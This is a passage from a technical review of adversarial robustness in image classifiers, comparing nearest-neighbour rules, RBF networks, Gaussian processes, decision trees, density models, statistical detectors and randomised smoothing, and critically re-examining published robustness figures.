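Hagai and Weiss anticipated part of this objection by training another version of TRADES on both L2 and L-infinity changes. On the CIFAR-10 pairs, it scored 28.6% under L2 changes, hardly better than the version trained on L-infinity changes alone. This is evidence that the choice of training attack doesn't explain the whole gap. But the double training seems to have gone wrong on MNIST, where it reduced robust accuracy under L-infinity changes from 97.1% to 5.8%. An L2 budget of 8.4 is large enough on MNIST to turn one digit into another, and a network can't learn to give both answers to the same image.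 Training on smaller L2 changes would have been a better test.

Averaging the results for the two norms is an odd way to summarise them, because the averages of 55.8% for nearest neighbours and 50.6% for the networks don't measure resistance under either budget. The L2 budget includes every permitted L-infinity change, so the L2 column already measures resistance to both kinds of change. Nearest neighbours lead that column by 25 points on CIFAR-10. Under the usual L-infinity budget, the networks lead by almost 15 points.

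The 5.2-point gap is also small compared with the variation between pairs of classes. The average score has a standard deviation across pairs of 9.6 points for nearest neighbours and 13.7 for the networks. If the pairs and the two sets of scores were independent, the standard error of the gap would be about 2.5 points, so chance alone probably wouldn't produce it. But each class appears in nine pairs, so the 45 pairs are weaker evidence than 45 separate problems would be. The gap also doesn't show that nearest neighbours would win on a particular pair.

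The comparison favours the networks in one respect. Hagai and Weiss calculated the robust accuracy of nearest neighbours exactly, but attacked the networks mainly with the cross-entropy version of Auto-PGD, which gives only an upper bound. The networks' true scores may be lower, because ordinary networks that the team stopped training early still scored 53.2% under L-infinity changes of 8/255, with a clean accuracy of only 74.3%, whereas networks without adversarial training usually score close to zero at that budget. The attack isn't necessarily at fault, since some of these networks may have given nearly the same answer to every image, which would also produce a score near 50%. A stronger set of attacks could show whether the reported scores are too high.

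### The MNIST figures don't fit together

On MNIST, nearest neighbours scored 85.4% under L2 changes and 79.4% under L-infinity changes. The L2 score can't be the higher of the two if both figures describe the same images and the same set of valid inputs, because the L2 limit of 8.4 allows every L-infinity change of up to 0.3.

Chance is unlikely to explain why the averages for the two norms differ by six points in the wrong direction, even if Hagai and Weiss drew different test digits for each norm. They used 100 test digits for each of 45 MNIST pairs, so each average rests on 4,500 test cases. Chance should make the difference between the averages vary by about one point, or perhaps two or three if many digits appear in several pairs. The calculation may instead have kept pixel values between 0 and 1 under one norm but not the other, which could reverse the order.

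Neither explanation would account for the size of the L2 figure. In Wang, Liu and colleagues' tests on 8s and 0s, moving a digit in a straight line towards a nearby training digit of the other class flipped the label after an average L2 change of 2.89. Every image on such a line is valid because it blends two valid images. At most about 34% of the digits can therefore need a change of 8.4 or more, since a larger share would push the average above 2.89 even if the other digits needed no change. An average of 85% over all pairs is hard to reconcile with this, unless 8s and 0s are unusually easy to confuse or the two papers measured pixels on different scales.

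The 85.4% is therefore probably wrong, as is the 82.4% average that depends on it. The Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 figures are both in a possible order. The Fashion-MNIST figures use the same very large budget, but the CIFAR-10 budget is small enough to make those results plausible. The CIFAR-10 figures are the best evidence in the paper, though an independent check would be useful.

### Robustness on training images

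Hagai and Weiss also stress that nearest neighbours had 100% robust accuracy on the training images of every CIFAR-10 pair under both norms, whereas the tuned networks reached only 74.6% under L-infinity and 29.3% under L2. They consider this a significant advantage because adversarial training directly optimises robustness on the training images and still falls short of 100%.

But perfect robustness on the training images is little evidence of robustness on new ones. The nearest-neighbour rule is perfectly robust on the training images because it stores them, and its robust accuracy fell to 58.8% and 53.0% on test images. Networks can show a similar gap. Prach and Lampert trained networks whose scores can't change faster than the input does, which makes it easy to prove that a prediction is safe. After 3,000 passes through the CIFAR-10 training set, one of them had almost perfect provable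 accuracy on the training images against L2 changes of length 1, but it did much worse on test images.

### Why pixel distance is robust and inaccurate

The two-class results also imply that nearest neighbours would do poorly on all ten CIFAR-10 classes at once. The rule gets a pair wrong when the wrong class has a training image closer to the test image than any from the right class. This happened for 24.9% of test images on average, so about 2.2 of the nine wrong classes, on average, have a closer image than the right class does. The ten-class rule is right only if none of them does, so its clean accuracy can't exceed 75% and is probably far lower.

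Measurements by Prach and Lampert help explain why. They split CIFAR-10 images into 3,072 principal components, which are patterns ranked by how much the images vary along them. The top 16 components account for about 72% of the variation, but a network given only those components classifies 43% of test images correctly. The components after the first 512 account for only about 2% of the variation, yet a network given only those classifies about 85% correctly.

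Each principal component contributes to the average squared distance between two random images in proportion to its variance. Pixel distance therefore depends mostly on a few strong patterns that carry little information about the object, and hardly at all on the faint ones that networks use to recognise it. An attacker can fool a network by slightly altering the faint patterns, but this hardly changes the distances. This insensitivity protects the nearest-neighbour rule, but it probably also makes the rule inaccurate on photographs.

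Hagai and Weiss do not recommend using the pixel-based rule, but they hope that nearest neighbours in some other feature space could be both accurate and robust. The distance guarantee would then apply to changes in the features, and it would protect against small changes to the image only if those could not change the features much.

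## Kernel machines, decision trees and density models

The nearest-neighbour rule always gives an answer, however far an image is from every training image. Some other distance-based classifiers report almost no confidence for such distant images, which could help against an attacker if their errors did come with low confidence.

### Radial basis functions

Each unit of a radial basis function (RBF) network stores a centre μ, which is a point in the space of images. In the simplest version, it responds to an image x with

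$$\exp\big(-\gamma\,\|x-\mu\|_2^2\big)$$

where γ sets how fast the response falls with distance. The response is 1 at the centre and approaches zero in every direction, whereas a linear score keeps growing as an image moves along the weights. With γ = 0.04, the response is 0.37 at a distance of 5 and 0.02 at a distance of 10. Changing every pixel of an MNIST digit by 0.25 gives a perturbation of L2 length 7. Even at right angles to the line from the centre, this adds 49 to the squared distance and cuts the response to about a seventh.

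Goodfellow and colleagues tested a shallow RBF network on MNIST with an L-infinity budget of 0.25. It got 55.4% of the perturbed digits wrong, far fewer than softmax regression or the deep maxout network had under the same attack. Its average confidence was 1.2% on those errors and 60.6% on clean digits. (A winning digit can have a confidence of 1.2% only because the ten outputs don't have to add up to 1.)

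They called such networks "naturally immune" in the sense that the networks have low confidence when fooled. "Immune" is too strong a word for a classifier that is wrong more than half the time. Low confidence helps only if the system can decline to answer, and any threshold for declining will also reject some clean digits, though the two averages don't show how many.

The same RBF network did very well on pure random noise, never giving any digit a probability above 0.5. Softmax regression gave some digit a probability that high on 59.8% of the noise images, and a maxout network did so on 98.35%.

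The attack may also have understated how confident the RBF network's errors can be. The fast gradient sign method raises the loss on the right label, which it can do by moving the image away from the right centre without bringing it closer to a wrong one. An attacker who wants a confident error would move the image towards a wrong centre. Suppose the image and a wrong centre differ in 64 pixels, each black in one and white in the other, so that the distance between them is 8. Moving those pixels by 0.25 towards the centre reduces the distance to 6, which raises the wrong unit's response from 8% to 24% when γ is 0.04.

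A support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel adds a constant to a weighted sum of responses of the same form, each centred on a training image. Far from all the training images, only the constant is left, and its sign decides the label. In *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015) compared this machine with six other classifiers on telling handwritten 2s from 6s. It appeared to be the hardest to fool and had a clean accuracy of 99.75%. But they attacked it with gradient descent, which may not have found the smallest changes that fool it. Fawzi and colleagues' results on digits also suggest that Gaussian kernels are relatively hard to fool.

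Goodfellow and colleagues tried putting RBF units in deep networks, but every model that resisted perturbations also had a high error rate on its own training data. They noted too that RBF units don't tolerate ordinary transformations of the input. Shifting a digit sideways by a few pixels can move the image far from a unit's centre without changing which digit it is. *Deep-RBF Networks Revisited* (2018) reports that relatively few perturbations transferred between deep RBF networks and convolutional ones, but this is weaker evidence of robustness than resisting a direct attack would be.

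The shallow network's robust accuracy on MNIST was therefore at most 44.6% at a budget of 0.25. The one-step attack was not exact, and the comparison does not include the network's clean accuracy.

### Gaussian processes and their uncertainty

A Gaussian process classifier treats the score function as unknown and assumes that nearby inputs have similar scores. It usually measures nearness with the same RBF formula, here written k. The model produces a mean score and a variance, which measures how uncertain it is about that score. With one noise-free training example, labelled y = +1 or −1, the regression version gives

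$$\text{mean}=y\,k(x,x_1),\qquad \text{variance}=1-k(x,x_1)^2$$

The variance is zero at the training example and rises to 1 far away from it. For classification, the model converts the score into a probability. If perturbations push images away from the training data, the variance should rise and reveal the attack.

In *How Wrong Am I?*, Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues (2017) tested a defence that rejects any input whose predicted mean or variance falls outside the range covering 95% of ordinary test inputs. They tried it on spam, malware and two pairs of MNIST digits. It worked well on spam, except against Carlini and Wagner's attacks. Results were mixed for 1s against 9s, and poor for malware and for 3s against 8s. None of the attacks tried to keep the variance low, so this was an easy test for the defence.

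A year later, some of the same team designed an attack that did target the model's uncertainty. In *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018) searched for the smallest L2 change that would make a Gaussian process give a wrong answer with confidence above 0.95 and no more uncertainty than on the original input. The attack succeeded every time, except that the confidence often stopped just short of the target, at about 0.948.

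Hiding the attack from the uncertainty measure barely increased the size of the perturbation. The average perturbation (an L2 measure per feature) grew from 0.029 to 0.030 for 3s against 8s and stayed at 0.053 for 1s against 9s. Many of these inputs also fooled a Bayesian neural network, which expresses uncertainty by sampling different weights, and it was often confident about them. The Gaussian processes had only 750 training examples each because the method scales badly, so one trained on more data might do better. Even so, the result is strong evidence against relying on this kind of uncertainty to detect an attacker who knows about it.

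A proof could give stronger protection than a detector. *Adversarial Vulnerability Bounds for Gaussian Process Classification* (2019) derives a bound on the size of the attack needed to cause a confident error. It measures size by the number of input values changed, not by how much each one changes, which differs from the L2 and L-infinity measures. The bound doesn't rule out low-confidence errors.

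In the 2017 tests, clean accuracy on 3s against 8s was 94.4%, compared with 98.6% for a deep network. On 1s against 9s, both models reached 99.6%. The 2018 attack had no fixed budget, so it doesn't measure robust accuracy at a given perturbation size. Its search was also local rather than exact, so smaller perturbations may exist.

### How one threshold can flip a tree

A decision tree only compares single input values with thresholds and doesn't use distance. If a pixel is 0 and the threshold is 0.01, raising the pixel by three steps on the 0 to 255 scale sends the image down the other branch, where every later comparison may be different.

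Ordinary training does little to keep a tree's thresholds away from the data values, because it scores a split by how well it sorts the examples, not by how close they are to the threshold. More than 80% of MNIST pixel values are exactly 0 or 1, and any threshold in between separates those two values equally well. Andriushchenko and Hein (2019) found in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* that ordinary trees trained on 2s and 6s often split very close to 0 or 1.

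Combining trees in a random forest doesn't remove the problem, and neither does boosting, which adds trees one at a time to correct earlier trees' errors. Under an L-infinity budget, an attacker can push a different pixel across a threshold in each tree, and the effects add up as they do in a linear classifier.

Finding the smallest change to an input that alters a forest's prediction is hard in the worst case. Kantchelian and colleagues proved this by turning logic puzzles into forests, with one tree for each condition the solution must meet. An input gets a positive score only if it satisfies every condition, so a fast method that worked on every forest would also solve every such puzzle quickly. The search is usually easier for forests produced by ordinary training.

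They wrote the search as a mixed-integer linear program, a standard type of problem that includes yes-or-no variables. For a pixel with K thresholds in increasing order, let p₁ to p_K be 1 if the pixel is below the corresponding threshold and 0 otherwise. For each leaf, let l be 1 if the image reaches it, and let v be the leaf's contribution to the score. If the original score is negative, the perturbed image has to satisfy

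$$p_1\le p_2\le\dots\le p_K,\qquad \sum_{\text{leaves of each tree}}l=1,\qquad \sum_{\text{all leaves}}v\,l\ge 0$$

The first condition rules out contradictions, such as a pixel below 0.2 but not below 0.6. The second makes the image reach exactly one leaf in each tree, and further conditions link that leaf to the answers along its path. The third requires the label to change. Since the forest's output doesn't change while a pixel stays between two adjacent thresholds, the solver only has to consider moving each pixel to the nearest edge of an interval. Once the solver finishes, its answer is the true margin.

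On 100 digits that every model classified correctly, boosted trees and random forests were the easiest models to fool under L2, L-infinity and two other measures. Their clean error rates were 0.25% and 0.20%, compared with 1.5% for logistic regression. The network's margins came from gradient descent and may be overstated, so we can't tell from them whether trees are easier to fool than networks. But the logistic regression margins were exact, and the trees were easier to fool than logistic regression. This is strong evidence against the idea that a simpler method is safer by default.

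In *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) report that, on the same task and with the same number of trees, ordinary boosted trees had an average exact L-infinity margin of 0.064, or about 16 steps on the 0 to 255 scale.

Kantchelian and colleagues tried to make the boosted trees more robust by adding perturbed digits to the training set at every round of boosting, each with up to 28 pixels changed by any amount. The new model was harder to fool than any other when perturbations were measured by the number of pixels changed, but easier to fool than the original trees under L2 and L-infinity. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because boosting never revises its early trees, so the fragile ones from the first rounds stay in the model.

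### Trees trained for the worst case

Chen and colleagues changed how each split is chosen. An attacker can push any training example within epsilon of a candidate threshold to either side. Their method looks for the worst arrangement of these examples, scores the split on it, and picks the threshold with the best score. In their ten-point illustration, one split classifies eight points correctly, but an attacker can flip all ten. A split on the other feature classifies only seven correctly, but an attacker can't change any of those.

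Checking every arrangement would take too long, so for boosted trees the method tries only four: no examples move, all uncertain examples go left, they all go right, or they swap sides.

On MNIST 2s and 6s, robust splitting raised the average exact margin from 0.064 to 0.315 and lowered clean accuracy only from 99.8% to 99.7%, though the trees had to be deeper. On cod-rna, a genetic dataset with eight features, the margin rose only from 0.034 to 0.054, and accuracy fell from 96.5% to 88.0%. MNIST suits this method unusually well because its pixels are nearly black and white, which leaves a wide gap for a safe threshold.

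The measured gain was also larger with the exact search. A second attack, which uses only the model's labels, found average changes of 0.168 for the ordinary trees and 0.406 for the robust ones on the digits. The improvement by this measure is 2.4 times instead of 4.9, mainly because the second attack overstated the margins of the ordinary trees.

Andriushchenko and Hein trained boosted trees on a guarantee instead. Let f_t be the contribution of tree t towards the right class. Then

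$$\min_{\|v\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \sum_t f_t(x+v)\ \ge\ \sum_t\ \min_{\|v\|_\infty\le\epsilon} f_t(x+v)$$

The right-hand side lets the attacker choose a different perturbation for each tree, which no real attacker can do. If the total is still positive, the prediction is safe. Calculating the total is much faster than the exact search because it only requires checking the leaves of each tree that the image could reach within the budget. Each new tree has to reduce the loss calculated from this pessimistic total.

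They compared the methods on two-class tasks, using the exact search to measure robust accuracy. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy.

| Task and L-infinity budget | Ordinary boosted trees | Chen and colleagues' trees | Andriushchenko and Hein's trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 2s and 6s, 0.3 | 99.6%, 10.4% | 99.5%, 93.1% | 99.3%, 96.2% |
| Sandals and sneakers, 0.1 | 98.3%, 0.2% | 96.9%, 86.8% | 96.4%, 92.0% |
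| Breast cancer records, 0.3 | 99.3%, 19.0% | 99.3%, 86.9% | 99.3%, 93.4% |
| Speed signs 30 and 70, 8/255 | 85.8%, 68.6% | 88.5%, 71.2% | 86.2%, 79.1% |

Ordinary trees aren't always fragile. On another pair of road signs, they kept 94.0% robust accuracy at 8/255 without any special training, and Chen and colleagues' method lowered this to 90.3%.

Andriushchenko and Hein's trees did much worse on photographs than on handwritten digits. On MNIST, at a budget of 0.3, they had 97.3% clean and 87.5% robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of photographs, they had only 41.5% and 25.3% at a budget of 8/255. This was better than some networks trained for provable robustness, but the best of those networks reached 49.5% clean and at least 32.0% robust accuracy. The comparison, from 2019, shows how much accuracy networks then gave up for a proof of robustness. It doesn't show that trees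 are good at recognising photographs, and Andriushchenko and Hein recommend their method mainly for tabular data.

For such tables, trees have the advantage that an exact check is often possible, though it can be slow. Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, found that checking time grew exponentially, or as a large power, with the depth and number of trees. The methods that combined good results with quick training tended to produce models that took a long time to check. Deeper ordinary trees also seemed easier to fool on the larger or more complex datasets, so adding depth to gain accuracy may reduce robustness.

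### Asking which class produced the image

A density model learns what the inputs of each class look like and asks which class would most probably have produced the one in front of it. By Bayes' rule, it picks the class y with the largest value of

$$p(x\mid y)\,p(y)$$

where p(y) is how common the class is and p(x | y) is the probability density of the input within that class. The hope is that such a model has to account for the whole image and can't rely on a few convenient cues. It can also flag an input that is improbable under every class.

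The simplest density models give little support to this hope. Two of them, the naive Bayes spam filter and Ilyas and colleagues' pair of Gaussian distributions with a shared covariance, reduce to linear classifiers. In the earlier example, two measurements average +1 and +0.1 in one class and −1 and −0.1 in the other, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.01. If they vary independently within each class, consider what happens when an attacker moves a typical example of the first class from (1, 0.1) to (1, −0.1). The second measurement is now exactly typical of the wrong class. The first is two standard deviations from that class's average, so the example's density under its most likely class is only about 7 times lower than before. A filter for improbable inputs would probably let it through, and the model would assign the wrong class a probability of almost 1.

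A kernel density model is safer. It places a small Gaussian bump of width σ on every training image and adds up the bumps for each class. Suppose each class has n images, the closest image of the right class is at distance a and the closest of any wrong class is at distance b. The right class contributes at least one bump at distance a, and a wrong class contributes at most n bumps at distance b. Combining this with the triangle inequality shows that no change of L2 length below

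$$\frac{b-a}{2}-\frac{\sigma^2\ln n}{a+b}$$

can alter the answer. The first term is the nearest-neighbour guarantee, and the second is the price of adding up many bumps. With distances of 6 and 8, 5,000 images per class and a width of 0.5, the guarantee is 0.85 instead of 1. A model with very narrow bumps behaves like the nearest-neighbour rule, and it has the same weakness on photographs.

One way around this is to replace the stored images with a learned generator for each class and measure how closely each generator can reproduce the input. Schott and colleagues' Analysis by Synthesis (2018) applies this approach to MNIST. Diffusion classifiers similarly compare how well an image generator removes noise from the picture when given each possible label. Both methods depend on neural networks with learned layers of representation, so neither is a simpler statistical method, and any robustness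 they have would not support the critics' claim about simplicity.

Modelling the inputs doesn't by itself make a layered model robust either. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a multi-prediction deep Boltzmann machine, a layered density model that can classify digits without a separate classifier on top, so they could test the density model itself. Its clean accuracy on MNIST was 99.12%, but its robust accuracy at an L-infinity budget of 0.25 was at most 2.5%, even though the attack wasn't exact.

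## Statistical tests and noise averaging added to deep networks

Deep networks have their greatest advantage over simple methods in recognising what a photograph shows, so a natural compromise is to use a network for recognition and add a simple statistical safeguard. The safeguard might test whether an input looks unusual, compare the features it produces in the network with those of the training images, or average the network's predictions over random noise.

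### How a test is meant to reveal a perturbation

A detector only has to flag an input as unusual, without determining its correct label, so that the system can reject it.

One test for adversarial images uses principal components, the ranked patterns along which images vary. Ordinary images contain very little of the lowest-ranked patterns, so an image that contains a lot of them is suspicious.

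A density estimate usually works on the network's features instead. Let h(x) be the list of numbers that the last hidden layer produces for image x, and let t be the label the network gives it. The detector computes

$$\text{density}(x)=\frac{1}{n_t}\sum_{s}\exp\left(-\frac{\|h(x)-h(s)\|_2^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

where the sum runs over the training images s with label t, n_t is their number and σ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. A low density means that the network has called the image a cat although its features are far from those of the training cats.

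A two-sample test examines a batch of images and asks whether they come from the same source as a set of clean ones. A common measure is the maximum mean discrepancy,

$$\text{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}[k(x,x')]+\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

where k scores the similarity of two images, x and x′ are clean images, and y and y′ come from the new batch. The result is near zero if images resemble each other as much across the two sets as within them. To decide how large a value is too large, the tester mixes the two sets, splits them again at random and recomputes the value many times. If the real value is higher than 95% of the shuffled ones, the test raises an alarm. A clean batch will set it off at most 5% of the time.

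### Ten detectors and an informed attacker

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers, including all of these types. An attacker who knew about the detector could evade it in all ten cases. Six of the detectors were much less effective than their designers believed, even against an attack not designed to evade them.

On MNIST, the principal components separated clean from perturbed digits only because the attack had lightened some pixels around the edge of the image. Those pixels are almost always black in clean images, and the lowest-ranked components consist mostly of them. An attacker could avoid detection by leaving the edge unchanged. On CIFAR-10, whose images have no such border, the components showed no detectable difference between clean and perturbed images.

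A related defence gives the network only the highest-ranked components. When a small fully connected network received only 25 of the 784, fooling it took a change nearly three times as large. But almost all ordinary convolutional networks were still harder to fool, and they were also more accurate.

The density estimate failed on CIFAR-10 even against an attack that wasn't designed to evade it. In 80% of cases the perturbed image had a higher density than the original, presumably because the attack had moved its features among those of the wrong class. On MNIST the detector worked until Carlini and Wagner added a penalty to the attack's loss that fell to zero only when the image's density exceeded the median for the training images. This raised the average L2 change from 2.05 to 3.81, large enough for people to start noticing. The attacker didn't need the defender's data, because a density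 estimate built from a separate 5% of the training images worked just as well.

When applied to the images themselves, the two-sample test failed to detect the attack on MNIST using batches of 100 images. On CIFAR-10, it failed even when using all 10,000 test images.

The most resistant detector used dropout, which switches off random units in the network. It ran the network 30 times with different units off and flagged the image if the answers varied too much. It caught 95% of ordinary attacks on CIFAR-10, and the first attack designed against it failed 60% of the time. A second attack succeeded by looking for a change that would fool many random versions of the network at once. This required a larger perturbation, but on CIFAR-10 the change was still invisible. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* calls this the only one of the ten detectors that was "not completely broken".

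These failures suggest that the statistical signs of a perturbation mostly come from the way the attacker searched. An attacker who searches only for a small change that produces a wrong label doesn't control the image's other properties, and a detector can notice when those are unusual. But a detector that computes one number adds only one condition, and the attacker can adjust the perturbation in thousands of dimensions. Unless that number is closely tied to the error itself, meeting the condition shouldn't require a much larger perturbation. In Grosse, Smith and colleagues' attack on Gaussian processes, evading the uncertainty measure likewise barely enlarged the perturbation.

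### Detectors since 2025

Some recent detectors have still not been tested against such an attacker. The detector in *Deep Learning Models Are Vulnerable, but Adversarial Examples Are Even More Vulnerable* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) slides a dark square across the image and measures how uncertain the network becomes at each position. Perturbed images tend to lie near a decision boundary, so covering part of one should make the network more uncertain than covering part of a clean image. On CIFAR-10, with a 7-by-7-pixel square, the detector's accuracy ranged from 62.5% to 96% depending on the attack, where guessing would give 50%. Against PGD, it caught 75% of perturbed images and wrongly flagged about 23% of clean ones.

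Even these figures are inflated, because the team picked the best threshold separately for each attack. They also compare the detector's 76% accuracy against PGD with a success rate of about 47% for adversarial training, but the two numbers aren't comparable because an adversarially trained network has to name the right class out of ten, while the detector only has to answer yes or no. None of the attacks was designed to evade the detector. Those whose outputs looked most like clean inputs were mostly attacks that take many gradient steps, probably because they continue after the label has flipped and end up farther from the boundary. An attacker who deliberately moved inputs farther from the boundary might evade the detector more often.

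*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) describes a detector for vision-language models and tests it on familiar data, new data and new kinds of attack. New kinds of attack are a fair test of generality, but they aren't designed to evade the detector. By contrast, *GraphRectify* (2026) uses attacks that try to fool the classifier and its detector together, and acknowledges that detectors which look reliable against ordinary attacks can often be bypassed.

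*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applies the two-sample test to a network's features. It measures how widely the features of a batch are spread, and how much each image's features move when random noise is added to the image. On CIFAR-10, with an L-infinity budget of 4/255, a test combining the two measures detected every batch of ten perturbed images. Two-sample tests had looked hopeless on raw images, and this result makes them somewhat more credible.

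They then attacked their own tests with a version of PGD designed to also keep the measured difference small. The table gives the share of fully perturbed batches that each test detected.

| Test | 10 images, ordinary PGD | 10 images, adaptive attack | 50 images, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of features | 100% | 19% | 61% |
| Response to noise | 49% | 39% | 91% |
| Both combined | 100% | 82% | 100% |

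The combined test did much better than either of its parts under the adaptive attack. It may be hard to evade both measures at once, or the attack's search may have worked badly on the combined measure. The results don't show which. Tramèr and colleagues broke defences that had passed their designers' own adaptive tests, which is a reason for caution about this result.

The perturbation budget Zhou and colleagues used also made detection easier. In Carlini and Wagner's tests, an average L2 change of 0.169 was enough to make an undefended CIFAR-10 network assign a chosen wrong label. Spread evenly over the image, that is about 0.8/255 per pixel value, a fifth of Zhou and colleagues' budget.

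A more basic limit is that a batch test doesn't identify which images were perturbed. When only ten images in a batch of 50 were perturbed, the combined test raised the alarm 35% of the time, even against ordinary PGD. Batch testing could help a company notice a sustained attack, but an attacker who needs to get a single image through can hide it among many clean ones.

Another kind of detector flags users who send many similar images, as query attacks do. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reports that an adaptive attack got past such a detector only by adding a lot of noise. This kind of detector would be of little use against a transfer attack, which doesn't need repeated queries to the target model.

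### Neighbours at every layer

Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, built the nearest-neighbour rule into the network itself. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the training images through an ordinary trained network and store what each layer produces.
2. Run the new image through the network, and at each layer find the k training images with the most similar output.
3. For each possible label, count the neighbours across all layers that have a different label, and choose the label with the fewest.
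4. Compare that count with the counts for a set of clean images kept aside. The share of clean images with a count at least as high is the credibility of the answer.

Papernot and McDaniel's deep k-nearest neighbours method finds the training images closest to an input at each layer of a network and counts their labels as votes. A perturbed panda should still be close to other pandas in the early layers and move towards another class only in the later ones, so its neighbours should disagree. The input's credibility is the share of clean images whose neighbours disagree at least as much. With four layers and 75 neighbours at each, there are 300 votes. If 290 of them are for "panda", ten disagree, and if 5% of the clean images have ten or more disagreeing neighbours, the credibility is 5%. Papernot and McDaniel found that existing attacks produced images with low credibility, and that adaptive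 attacks often had to change what the image showed.

Sitawarin and Wagner (2020), in *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*, attacked the method again. A neighbour vote has no useful gradient, so they replaced it with a smooth loss that pulls the image's features towards those of a few training images of a wrong class and away from those of nearby images of the right class. They updated the choice of training images during the search, and started some searches from images of a wrong class to avoid getting stuck. On a plain single-neighbour rule, where the smallest successful change could be found exactly, their attack's changes were about 11% larger than that minimum.

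The table shows the average L2 change that fooled each classifier on 100 MNIST digits it had originally got right.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Average L2 change |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 98.8% | 1.40 |
| Deep k-nearest neighbours on that network | 98.8% | 1.75 |
| Five nearest neighbours on pixels | 96.7% | 2.19 |
| Adversarially trained network | 96.5% | 2.83 |
| Deep k-nearest neighbours on the adversarially trained network | 97.7% | 2.46 |

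Adding the neighbour vote to an ordinary network made it about 26% harder to fool without reducing its accuracy, a real but small gain by this measure. Plain neighbours on pixels were harder to fool but two points less accurate, and the adversarially trained network was harder to fool than either. Adding the vote to the adversarially trained network reduced the change needed to fool it but recovered some accuracy. All five figures are upper bounds on the average margin, and the networks were tested with a different attack from the neighbour methods, so small gaps between them mean little. The figure for neighbours on pixels could be well above the true average, since Wang, Liu and colleagues found an exact average of 1.49 for a single neighbour on MNIST.

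Another method pools features from several layers before looking for neighbours. An earlier attack needed an average change of 2.01 to fool it, which made it look 44% more robust than the undefended network. The new attack needed an average change of only 1.26, less than for the undefended network.

Credibility, which measures how an image ranks among clean ones, resisted attack better than the vote. Sitawarin and Wagner needed an average change of 3.39 to get a wrong answer that 98% of the neighbours supported. People could see the change, and it made the digit look partly like the wrong one. They suggest that credibility may be a good filter on MNIST, though a better attack could prove them wrong. But those wrong answers had a credibility of about 0.275, so a filter strict enough to reject them would also reject roughly 27% of clean digits.

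### Why the pixel guarantee doesn't carry over

The distance guarantee for nearest neighbours also holds in feature space, but there it covers changes to the features, and the attacker changes pixels. Suppose the network can stretch a small change to the image by a factor of up to L on its way to the layer in question. The guarantee in pixels is then

$$\|v\|_2<\frac{\delta_h}{2L}$$

where δ_h is the gap between the distances to the closest wrong-class and right-class images, measured in features. With feature distances of 6 and 8, the features can safely move by 1. If L is 50, the image can safely move by only 0.02. On raw pixels L is exactly 1, so the problem never arises.

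Ordinary training doesn't keep L small, so an attacker can use non-robust features to move the image next to the wrong neighbours. Sitawarin and Wagner recognise this in an earlier paper, *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* (2019), and rely on the network to map inputs to features robustly. The robustness then has to come mainly from the network, and the nearest-neighbour search can only preserve it.

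### A majority vote over noise

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee in pixels without needing to know anything about L. It replaces a classifier f with a new one, g, that gives the most common answer over noisy copies of the image. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) writes it essentially as

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\ P\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big),\qquad \eta\sim N(0,\sigma^2I)$$

so that each pixel value gets its own Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. If the winning class has a probability p above one half, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no change of L2 length below

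$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the answer of g. The inverse normal function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations, so that Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28.

To see why this holds, imagine the region of all images that f calls "cat", and the cloud of noisy copies around x, a share p of which falls inside that region. If the attacker moves x by v, the cloud moves too and the region stays put. At any point z, the density of the cloud changes by the factor

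$$\exp\left(\frac{v\cdot(z-x)}{\sigma^2}-\frac{\|v\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

which depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of v. The cat region loses the most if it consists of the points where this factor is smallest. Those are all the points on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to v, with the attacker moving x towards it. Any other region that holds a share p of the original cloud keeps at least as much after the move.

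In this worst case, only the position along v matters, and the noise in that direction is an ordinary bell curve. For the region to hold a share p of the original cloud, its boundary must lie σΦ⁻¹(p) away from x. After the move, the share is

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|v\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

which stays above one half as long as v is shorter than R. For a linear classifier, R is exactly the true margin, so the formula can't be improved without using more information about f.

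If σ is 0.5 and 90% of the noisy copies get the label "cat", the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. On CIFAR-10, the noise has a typical length of about 27.7, or 43 times the radius. The same relation between random and worst-case changes holds for linear classifiers, and averaging over noise turns it into a guarantee for any classifier.

An L-infinity attacker can change all 3,072 values at once, and changing each by 2.9/255 already produces an L2 length of about 0.64. The guarantee therefore covers only 2.9/255 per value, well short of the usual 8/255. To cover 8/255 with the same noise, the network would have to give the same answer on about 99.975% of the noisy copies. In larger images, the same radius covers a smaller change per value, about 0.4/255 for ImageNet images with 150,528 values. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) notes that ordinary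 Gaussian smoothing certifies only an L2 ball, and that researchers have tried other kinds of noise to certify other shapes.

The certificate also doesn't mean that the answer is right. If an attacker goes beyond the radius, the perturbed image may get a wrong label with a large certificate of its own, so a large certificate doesn't show that nobody has tampered with the image. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* measures the strength of an attack by the size of the region around the perturbed image where the smoothed network provably keeps making the same mistake.

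### What smoothing costs

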